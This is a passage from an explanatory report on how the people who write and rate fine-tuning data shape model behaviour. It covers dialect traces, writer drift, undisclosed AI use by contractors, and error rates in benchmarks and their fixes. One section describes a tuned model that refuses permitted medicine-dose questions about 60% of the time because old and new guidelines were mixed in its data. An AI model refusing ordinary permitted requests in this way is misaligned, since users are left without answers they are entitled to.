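Chooi also looked for the word pairs behind the shift. "It is" and "is not" were among the pairs more common in both Nigerian English and Llama 2's chat answers. "It's a" and "it's not" were among those more common in both US English and Llama 3.1's chat answers. This fits research that describes Nigerian English as tending towards a formal register, in which avoiding contractions is a sign of education. Llama 3.1 became less formal, which is evidence against the idea that all chat training makes models more formal. However, Chooi cites a survey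 in which 87% of students at one Nigerian institution used contractions in writing, so younger annotators may not avoid them.

Contractions also depend on the kind of text. The US list includes "do you", "i was" and "and then", which suggest stories or conversation, while the Nigerian list includes "should be" and "such as", which suggest reports or essays. Chooi acknowledges that the two collections differ in subject matter as well as dialect, and found no pair without this problem. Part of the apparent shift could therefore be due to genre.

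Language models overuse the word "delve", and some commentators traced this to African annotators. The word was about four times as common in Chooi's Nigerian texts as in the US ones, but it appeared only five times in the Nigerian texts. Llama 2's chat model used it eight times as often as its base model, with counts of seven and one, so one more "delve" from the base model would have halved the ratio. Llama 3.1's chat model, supposedly trained without Nigerians, used it 12 times, more than Llama 2's did. Chooi draws no conclusion from these counts.

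The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about who did the work. Chooi infers from Scale AI's prominence, and from Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company, that Meta used Scale AI and that Nigerians on Remotasks worked on Llama 2. Data collected before March 2024 could also have gone into Llama 3.1. Meta changed other parts of its training between the two generations, including how it selected SFT data, and the Llama 2 models in the comparison are larger (13 billion parameters against 8 billion). Even if Nigerian annotators influenced Llama 2, the comparison cannot show whether they did so through writing demonstrations or through choosing between answers.

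### Word choice and the people who rate answers

Preference comparisons can change a model's vocabulary even if the people who make them write nothing. In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that probably became more common in scientific abstracts because of language models. They found no evidence that model architecture, algorithms or training data caused models to overuse these words, which left human feedback as a possible cause.

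*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 completed 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4. Juzek and Ward then had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts, and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the words the model favoured and the other few. They recruited participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, to resemble the workforce that companies often hire. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

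The preference is statistically significant but slight. It could still have a large effect, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest and can turn a slight preference for a word into constant use of it. SFT at its lowest loss only matches how often writers use the word. But Juzek and Ward recruited nobody from other regions for comparison, so the preference may have nothing to do with dialect. People who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. The preference also didn't extend to every word. Versions with "nuanced" won only 46.6% of the time, and Florida State University's *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?*, a news article about the earlier project, reports that participants in that project's experiment reacted worse to "delve" than to other buzzwords.

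*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) extended the comparison to six model families. On average, the instruction-tuned versions used "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" more than both their base versions and human authors. The researchers attribute this to preference learning, but the tuned versions had also been through SFT, so writers' vocabulary could account for part of the difference. They suggest checking the words against OLMo's training data, which its developer has published in full.

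### Two tests a developer can run

Developers are better placed than outsiders to settle such questions, because they can record who wrote each demonstration. With that record, they can hold out one writer at a time. In the example with the nurse, the developer would set aside half of the nurse's 300 demonstrations for testing. One model trains only on the other nine writers' work. Another trains on the same amount of data, but with the nurse's remaining 150 demonstrations in place of some of theirs. The developer then compares the two models on the answers set aside:

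gap = loss without the nurse − loss with the nurse

Both models are tested on the same prompts, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap between them. But the gap reflects both the nurse's style and medical content that no other writer covered. To separate the two, the developer could have another clinician answer perhaps 50 of the medical prompts, then retrain the model that lacked the nurse's answers with these added. If that model's medical answers lack the disclaimer, the disclaimer was the nurse's habit rather than a result of the medical content. Counting disclaimers in the output is more informative than measuring the loss, because the loss also rises when a model gives a good answer in different words.

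With 40 writers, this takes dozens of training runs, so a developer might use a small model and test only the most prolific writers. Geva and colleagues recommend an easier precaution, which is to have different people write the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model can get credit for copying the writers' habits.

The developer can also train a classifier to guess who wrote each answer. They should test it on unseen prompts and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most prolific writer. A high score may only mean that the writers covered different topics. If one writer is a nurse, for example, words like "dose" in a prompt would be enough to identify them. Training another classifier on the prompts alone shows how well topic predicts the writer. The most reliable remedy is to have several writers answer some of the same prompts, as in Chen and colleagues' data, and to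 classify groups of answers as well as single ones. The developer can then run the classifier on the tuned model's answers. If it attributes half of them, across all topics, to someone who wrote a tenth of the data, the model has probably picked up that person's style.

A recognisable writer isn't always a problem. BERT easily identified the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, yet holding that person's examples out of training lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs. The right response depends on whether the developer wants the writer's habit. If the nurse's disclaimer is useful, it belongs in the guidelines, where every writer will see it and the developer can say which questions call for it. If not, the nurse can stop using it, and a second clinician can take some of the medical prompts. Requiring one style from everyone would also hide the nurse's habits,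 and may have other benefits. Giving unreliable writers less weight in training wouldn't address the habits of a careful writer with a distinctive style.

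## Why does the writing change during a collection campaign?

A campaign can run for months. In that time, the medical answers might change because the nurse tires of the disclaimer and drops it, or because a pharmacist who writes twice as much replaces the nurse. The developer would respond differently to a change in one writer's habits than to a change in the team, and simple arithmetic can distinguish the two.

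### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose writers A and B each write half of the first batch. A averages 150 words per answer and B averages 210. In a later batch both write 10 words more, and B now writes 80% of the answers:

first batch: 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 210 = 180

later batch: 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 220 = 208

To see how much of the 28-word rise comes from the new mix of writers, keep their old averages and change only their shares:

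0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 210 = 198

The changed mix of A and B accounts for 18 words of the 28-word rise in the mean, and the other 10 come from the writers themselves. A developer who saw only the overall mean might tell everyone to be brief, even though returning A and B to equal shares would remove nearly two-thirds of the rise.

When writers change by different amounts, the split depends on whether the developer uses their old or new averages. If A had stayed at 150 words, the mean would have risen by 26 words, and the mix would account for 18 of those using the old averages or 21 using the new ones. A common compromise is the midpoint. Newcomers have no old average, so their whole effect counts as a change in the mix.

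The same method works for changes in the prompts. If later batches contain more requests for essays, answers will get longer on average even if nobody writes differently, so the developer should compare later essays with earlier ones.

### How steady is one person?

People also vary from day to day without any trend. In an experiment in *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own label 74% of the time, only slightly more often than two different people agreed (67%). The researchers had deliberately picked items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so ordinary items would probably give steadier results.

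Strict rules help people work much more consistently. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a specialist who corrected the grammatical analysis of formulaic medieval Latin documents. When identical phrases came up again weeks or months later, the specialist gave words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. This result comes from labelling, though, and someone writing an answer has far more choices to make, so their work probably varies more.

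Some of this variation has a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the text in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The labels came in much the same order both times, but shifted by one step.

Two people's judgments can also shift in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores. Agreement was bound to rise somewhat, because the 250 included texts on which they had disagreed sharply, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second try. Still, a developer who checks only whether writers agree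 with each other would miss a shift they share.

### Practice, fatigue and deadlines

The largest body of evidence from real writing comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), a study of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Over nine months, 2,674 people wrote short descriptions of parts of images, and over three months, 2,179 people wrote questions and answers about images. Other workers voted on whether each submission was correct. The results below are averages for people who completed at least 100 tasks.

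| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Correct questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Distinct word pairs in descriptions | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Distinct word pairs in questions | 60.7% | 54.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but phrasing became more repetitive. Most people's writing changed little, but about 7% of those who wrote descriptions and 2% of those who wrote questions came to rely on stock phrases that suit almost any image. Such phrases are true, so they pass a check for accuracy. Hata and colleagues think that workers find an approach that gets accepted and stick to it.

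Practice can also make answers fuller. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people each analysed 30 dialogues in which one speaker tries to influence another. They labelled the dialogues and wrote down the speaker's intentions, the other person's reactions and the possible consequences. They analysed about 174 more over two weeks, then redid the original 30 from scratch. Psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.27 consequences per dialogue the second time, up from 2.28, while the number barely changed for parents, teachers and adolescents. Average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes.

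People also became more likely to present consequences as possible instead of certain (335 changes in that direction, 74 in the other). Their language became more formal when they described intentions and more casual when they described reactions. Nobody had asked for these changes in style, and a model trained on the answers could learn them. Some of the added detail may come from reading the same dialogue twice.

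Markiewicz and colleagues also trained models on the labels from each round. The later labels gave slightly better scores. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.275 with the later labels and 0.268 with the earlier ones, on an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The test labels came from the same people, who had attended a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first round, so the later labels may have matched the test labels more closely without being more correct.

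By contrast, quality fell in a project where three students labelled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*). Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about ten weeks after the start. Two students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

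Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had levelled off. The fifth batch coincided with coursework deadlines. The students also spread later batches over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend paying attention to this timing. But we would also expect near-perfect agreement within a minute if the students sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

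The Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they were tired, but the students had to finish a dataset during term. That may be why fatigue shows in the students' project and hardly at all in the other. Contractors who write demonstrations can be in either position. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union Communications Workers of America, found that more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey covered many kinds of data work and did not examine what the workers produced.

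### Who stays and who leaves

Stricter standards may change who does the work more than how they do it. In a second experiment, which involved labelling rather than writing, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 people check image descriptions and randomly set the score they needed for their work to count at either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was 93–95% in every group, and the requirement had no significant effect on it. But of the 267 people who needed 96% and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%. A developer who raised the required score halfway through a campaign might see quality improve and conclude that the writers had learned something, when the weaker ones had left.

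Replacement writers may differ from the people they replace. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), crowdworkers marked paraphrases in news interviews, and those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers could not explain this and recruited everyone at once for later studies, which a company that needs demonstrations for months can't easily do.

Sometimes a project loses its whole team at once. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a former content marketer who joined a project run by the data company Mercor. Several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria for an ideal answer. The project paused two days after she started, and Mercor then cancelled it. Within days the company offered her different work, rating chatbot conversations. If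 a developer later restarts a project like this with new people, the new team will have the written guidelines but not the first team's habits and unwritten agreements.

### Guidelines and feedback

The people in charge also change their minds. InstructGPT's researchers revised their guidelines during the project, and experiments on grading suggest why this is hard to avoid. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners set criteria for a model's output and then grade it, using a task in which the model extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to require only that most of them were.

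Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Their participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but worked out those criteria by grading. One person twice gave a bad grade to output they thought was acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. Nobody in the study wrote demonstrations, but guideline authors are in a similar position because they can't foresee every way an answer might disappoint them.

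A revision isn't always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that experts and lay users also added criteria after seeing output, especially about formatting and readability. The researchers ask whether people had discovered what they wanted or had only reacted to the examples they had just seen. For instance, if the third batch happens to contain several rambling answers, the developer may add a strict word limit that spoils the answers to harder questions in the fourth.

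Reviewers' feedback can change writing even when the guidelines stay the same. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions under four procedures. The questions were harder when writers were trained, then repeatedly sent feedback from experts, and only those the experts judged qualified were kept. Using other crowdworkers' judgements instead of the experts' did not work, and neither did only asking writers to explain their questions. The successful procedure both taught writers and selected among them, so part of the gain may come from a change in who was writing.

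Feedback can also introduce specific phrases. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), crowdworkers wrote sentences for the same kind of task as MNLI. The researchers suggested idioms as a way to be more creative, and one worker then described something tough as having "seen better days". This is a single example, but a reviewer who gives the same tip to 40 writers could put a phrase into thousands of demonstrations.

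### Writers who use AI without saying so

Writing changes more abruptly when the writer starts pasting in a language model's answers than when the writer becomes tired or well practised. The technology news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The report drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One of them admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

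The documents tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, which they call unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, but are told to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. The documents also instruct them not to tell people why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

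Relying on a detector is risky. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers come from a model, and a detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It flags 125 answers in all, and 45 of those, more than a third, are honest work. Looking at many answers by the same person is safer, but other clues, such as speed and repetition, aren't conclusive either, because experienced writers also get faster and repeat themselves. Writers also can't easily rebut a suspicion if they never learn the reason for it.

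Cox doesn't establish how common the practice is. Much of the work Cox describes is rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses, so it is also unclear how many AI-written answers became demonstrations.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when summarising abstracts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a rate of about a third on a similar task, which they ran in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform for research participants. In a second experiment with 720 people, the rate was 28% with no restrictions and 16% when the researchers asked people directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Models have improved greatly since then and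 many more people use them, so these first estimates are a poor guide to model use among today's contractors.

In that second project, summaries that a classifier attributed to a model scored 45.6% on a measure of how similar they were to one another, compared with 27.1% for the rest. They also kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% compared with 31%). AI use can therefore make the data look both more consistent and better.

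When writers paste in a model's answers, the writing can change and errors can become harder to find. In the earlier example, ten writers answered the same 100 cooking questions, and each missed a different ten. Suppose six of them start pasting in answers from one model, which gets five questions wrong in the same way each time.

| | No AI use | Six writers use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 |
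| Questions where most answers are wrong | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The error rate falls and the writers agree more often, but a majority vote that used to be right on every question is now wrong on five. A developer who hires many writers so that their mistakes won't coincide loses that protection when they all consult the same model. The size of this effect is unknown, because real models don't always repeat their mistakes exactly and the 2023 projects measured similarity, not shared errors.

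### Detecting drift with anchor prompts

The most direct way to detect drift is to have writers answer the same prompts again in later batches. The developer chooses these anchor prompts and mixes them in with ordinary work. Since the prompts are fixed, a change in length, layout, hedging or accuracy must come from the writers or the instructions. The developer can measure how much individual writers drifted by comparing the earlier and later answers of those who stayed throughout. If newcomers answer the anchor prompts too, the developer can compare their answers with those of writers who left.

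The closest published test involves ratings instead of writing. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Both sets included the same human-written idea, which the participants didn't know they would see again. In between, the team adjusted its idea-selection system to fit the first ratings. The second set of AI ideas seemed better, but the participants also rated the repeated idea 0.44 points higher out of 10. The system's apparent improvement disappeared after the team corrected for that shift.

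The rise of 0.44 could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident of a real change. A single anchor therefore can't show that a particular person has changed, though it may suggest a shift across a group.

A rough calculation gives the number of repeats needed. Suppose one writer's two answers to the same prompt differ in length with a standard deviation of 50 words, even without drift. The average difference over n repeated answers then has a standard error of

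50 / √n

With 20 repeats this is 11 words, which is too large to detect the 10-word rise in the example of A and B. With 100 repeats, such as five anchors for each of 20 writers, it falls to 5 words, so a 10-word rise would just be detectable. The real figure is higher because answers by the same person tend to shift together.

Writers may remember an anchor and paste in their old answer, so the developer should leave several weeks between repeats and vary the wording slightly. Reviewers' standards also drift, so a reviewer judging whether answers have become better or worse should read old and new ones in one sitting, shuffled and without dates. Anchors can also help expose AI use if the developer gives the same prompts to popular models and looks for writers whose answers suddenly start to resemble the models' output.

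### What to do with old batches

Drift caused by a change in the guidelines is a particular problem when the developer merges the old and new batches. Suppose the old guidelines told writers to decline questions about medicine doses, and the new ones tell them to give the standard dose with a warning. The training set contains 600 refusals and 400 answers to similar questions. At the lowest SFT loss, the tuned model would refuse about 60% of the time, for no reason related to the user's question. Refusing and answering have no good middle ground, as a short answer and a long one might. If the old batches were mostly about painkillers and the new ones about antibiotics, the model might instead learn to refuse according to the type of medicine, a rule found in neither set of guidelines.

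One remedy is to put a version tag in each training prompt, such as "Guidelines: version 2", and always include the newest tag when people use the model. The model can still learn facts from old answers while associating the refusals with the old tag. This takes little work if the developer recorded which guidelines applied to each answer. However, if every answer about a rare medicine carries the old tag, the model has to generalize the new rule from other topics, and may keep refusing.

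Rewriting the old answers removes the contradiction and keeps the range of topics. At 15 minutes each, rewriting 10,000 demonstrations would take 2,500 hours. If the revision affects only 800 of them, rewriting those would take 200 hours. The editors can introduce new mistakes, and if only two or three people do the work, their habits will spread through the data.

Discarding the old answers takes no further work, but it wastes what the developer paid for them and can leave rare topics with no examples. It makes most sense when the old answers are also poor in other ways, or when the new batches cover the same topics.

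No published experiment seems to compare the three remedies on demonstrations. The nearest evidence comes from labelling hate speech and offensive language, where *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the layout of the task affected how well models performed after training on the labels. The researchers suspected fatigue and the order of the options but tested neither, and they did not study mixing data from different layouts. A developer can compare the remedies by training one copy of a small model with each, then testing all three copies on prompts for which the old and new guidelines require different answers. The reference answers should all follow the new guidelines, because a random sample from every batch would count some answers that follow the old ones as correct.

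## How often are demonstrations wrong, and does hiring subject experts help?

A demonstration can follow the latest guidelines exactly and still be factually wrong. These made-up examples show five common kinds of mistake.

| Fault | Prompt | Writer's answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Which country has the most people? | China | India overtook China in 2023 |
| Slip in calculation | What does an $80 coat cost at 25% off? | $55 | It costs $60 |
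| Misread question | How long does cooked rice keep? | Years, in a sealed container | That is true of dry rice |
| Unsupported citation | Does coffee dehydrate you? | Not in moderation, with a reference to a study | The study measured sleep |
| Confidence outside the writer's field | My heating is broken. Can I stop paying rent? | "Yes", from a pharmacist | It depends on local law |

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. Anyone can redo the sum, and a careful reader will notice that the user asked about cooked rice. A reviewer has to open the study to find the bad citation, and the reference makes the answer look more trustworthy to anyone who doesn't. The error in the rent answer is hardest to catch if the reviewer knows no more about tenancy law than the pharmacist.

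Many writers can also make the same mistake. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that "constant rate" is misread in many answer keys, with depreciation and percentage growth calculated as straight-line change. For example, a $20,000 car that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $16,200 after two years, but a writer who subtracts $2,000 each year gets $16,000.

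### What audits have found

Developers rarely publish error rates for their demonstrations. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports how often contractors agreed on comparisons, but not how many of their written answers were wrong. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, the question sets researchers use to test models. Experts have re-checked several of these, including the question writers' answers.

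MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Students helped collect its questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 100 questions per subject, and more than 9% had errors. Their estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, because some subjects have more questions than others. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57%.

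Many of MMLU's errors arose when someone copied the questions, for instance by splitting one option into two, so they are weak evidence of how often writers are wrong. Others are closer to writers' mistakes. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct but the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong. Some machine-learning questions rely on knowledge that is now outdated, and the law questions are based on US law but don't mention it.

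Even simple judgements can have high error rates. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was consistent with another. They had several language models judge 160 examples from each dataset. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either verdict. They concluded that 6.2% to 21.2% of the labels were wrong. These figures leave out any wrong labels that the models agreed with.

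Questions written by specialists also contain many faults. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that auditors from top US universities checked samples of 200 questions and discussed the errors they found with the organisers and question writers. Its final estimate is that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

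Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, applied a stricter standard in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Not all of the 73% that didn't pass unchanged had wrong answers. A question also failed if it was seriously ambiguous, and some revisions only fixed notation or the explanation behind a correct answer.

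Missing assumptions also inflate the fault counts in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave questions to physicists who work in the relevant subfield. The physicists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 86 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions. The second count is a minimum because they examined only the HLE questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They counted a missing assumption as a fault if the intended answer depended on it and a reader could not infer it.

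The result was similar in mathematics, where there is less room for dispute. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). It described the errors as "small but critical" (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

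### Why difficult benchmarks collect mistakes

HLE accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the answer in its answer key. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test and went to human reviewers. This filter removes easy questions, but it also favours questions whose answer key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong answer in the key. The models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so 190 of those remain. A model that correctly answers one of the 50 doesn't match the key, so it appears to have failed and the question stays in. If all 50 remain, the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to

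50 / (190 + 50) ≈ 21%

The reviewers could not be relied on to remove them, because the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

Ordinary demonstrations, such as those about cooking or everyday emails, don't go through this filter, so their error rate is probably lower than HLE's. But a developer can create the same problem by collecting demonstrations only for prompts where its current model disagrees with the writer. As the model improves, the writer is wrong in a larger share of those disagreements.

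### From a short answer to a long one

A benchmark answer is often one number or letter, so it is either right or wrong. A demonstration may contain dozens of claims. If an answer makes 30 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If each answer makes 30 claims and each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 26% of answers will contain an error. An audit could correctly report either figure. Real mistakes are less independent, since a writer who misunderstands the question may get ten claims wrong at once. Auditors also need to record how serious each mistake is, because a wrong date in a biography matters less than a wrong dose.

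HLE provides some evidence about longer writing, because contributors also had to explain their answers. Zhai and colleagues checked these explanations separately. Among the mathematics questions that failed their first check, 36.8% had a wrong answer and 65.9% had a faulty explanation. In biology and medicine, the figures were 38.2% and 66.4%. These percentages exclude the questions that passed, and an explanation could count as faulty because of a redundant step or a notation error. Contributors also had less reason to perfect their explanations, because HLE scores models only on their final answers.

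In SFT, by contrast, the model usually learns to imitate the explanation as well as the answer. Checking only the final answer could therefore let through a demonstration whose text is mostly unsound.

Mistakes in a public benchmark are also more likely to be found. Outsiders test many models on it, and a wrong answer in the key stands out when the strongest models all agree on a different one. HLE's organisers also paid people to report errors. Demonstrations are usually private, and people may never reread one after the reviewer approves it.

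### Do specialists do better?

The clearest comparison comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field chose the expected answer 65% of the time. Highly skilled people from outside the field did so 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

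The specialists' advantage is large, but GPQA's writers chose questions that a web search would not answer. The gap is probably much smaller on ordinary prompts, where searching helps. The specialists also missed about a third of the questions. Their score rises to 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight, but a second specialist still did not reach the writer's answer on about a quarter of the questions.

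GPQA's creators used this kind of agreement to select a harder subset, GPQA Diamond, made up of the 198 questions on which two specialists both chose the writer's answer and most non-specialists did not. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious questions in several benchmarks by comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models. It flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, slightly fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance. Nobody confirmed whether the six were wrong, and the researchers note that non-experts could not reliably judge them.

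Familiarity with the task can matter, in addition to knowledge of the subject. In Nahum and colleagues' project, the two researchers agreed on 75.7% of the disputed labels, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Crowdworkers agreed only 60.5% of the time, barely better than chance, on a broader sample that should have been easier. The researchers were experts in the guidelines, not in the subjects of the texts, and the more experienced crowdworkers did better than the others. Training generalists and letting them discuss difficult cases may therefore provide some of the benefit of hiring experts at lower cost.

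Local knowledge counts as expertise too. In *Fantastic Bugs*, a native Thai speaker reviewed the ThaiExam benchmark and found many questions with cultural biases and ambiguous wording. A developer that wants answers about Thai customs may do better with a careful Thai generalist than with a foreign professor.

None of these projects compared demonstrations. There seems to be no published experiment that trained one model on specialists' answers and another on generalists' answers to the same prompts in medicine, law or programming. AI companies are hiring specialists anyway. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) features reporters who do this work, including one who has worked for Meta. Journalists may be good at checking sources and writing clearly, but a politics reporter answering a prompt about kidney disease is a generalist.

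### What expertise does not fix

Specialists disagree with one another, as the HealthBench physicians did, and a reviewer from the same broad field may not know enough to resolve the disagreement. During HLE's audits, whether an answer was right sometimes depended on a decades-old paper or a basic concept that only one reviewer knew. Some HLE questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers find hard to check against published work.

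Experts also leave things out. Zhai and colleagues found that missing information was the most common fault in explanations for mathematics (40.1% of faults) and for biology and medicine (45.0%). The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' project filled similar gaps in questions by adding a boundary condition or stating which convention applied. A specialist may consider such details too obvious to mention, and so write a demonstration that only other specialists can follow.

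Suppose a user asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 40 km/h and back at 60 km/h. A mathematician might write only "Take the harmonic mean, 48 km/h." This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who expected 50 km/h understand why that is wrong. A more useful answer would choose a distance, such as 120 km each way, and show that the trip takes three hours out and two hours back, so the car covers 240 km in five hours.

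Specialist knowledge can even cause a mistake. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects. The target accepts a token t with probability

r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

The question was about the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The contributor answered "less than 1" because graphics chips do the two calculations slightly differently, which a novice wouldn't have known. The rate can fall below 1 in practice for this reason, but the question was about the theory.

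Job titles can also hide the limits of someone's knowledge. A campaign may label a cardiologist "doctor" and send them questions about skin rashes, tropical diseases and drug prices. They will know more than most people about the first two, but may be too confident to look anything up. It is safer to record writers' narrow specialities, let them decline prompts without losing pay, and require them to say when they relied on a source. Even a correct specialist answer can cause trouble if it contains facts that the base model never learned.

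A simple precaution is to have experts show their work. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors had to write out a solution to each question they submitted. In several cases, this exposed a mistake in the original question and led to a corrected answer. Other mistakes surfaced when contributors could see one another's questions and solutions. A campaign could ask experts for written solutions privately, even when the demonstration itself should be short.

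### What a correct answer costs

Whether to have experts write answers or only review them depends on their prices and error rates, and on how long it takes to check an answer. The numbers in this example are invented. A generalist charges $10 per answer and gets 20% wrong. An expert costs $90 an hour, takes 40 minutes to write an answer ($60), and gets 5% wrong. The expert can instead review a generalist's answer in 10 minutes ($15). Reviewing catches 75% of the wrong answers, and fixing each of those takes another 20 minutes ($30).

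Let g be the generalist's price, r the price of a review, e the generalist's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the price of a repair. If every repair succeeds and the reviewer never spoils a good answer, then

cost per correct answer = (g + r + e·c·f) / (1 − e·(1 − c))

With these numbers, that is

(10 + 15 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 30) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.25) = 29.50 / 0.95 ≈ $31.05

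In an example with a harder topic, the generalist gets 60% of answers wrong and the expert 10%. The reviewer still catches 75% of errors, but needs 25 minutes to check each answer ($37.50) and has to rewrite each wrong answer they find from scratch ($60).

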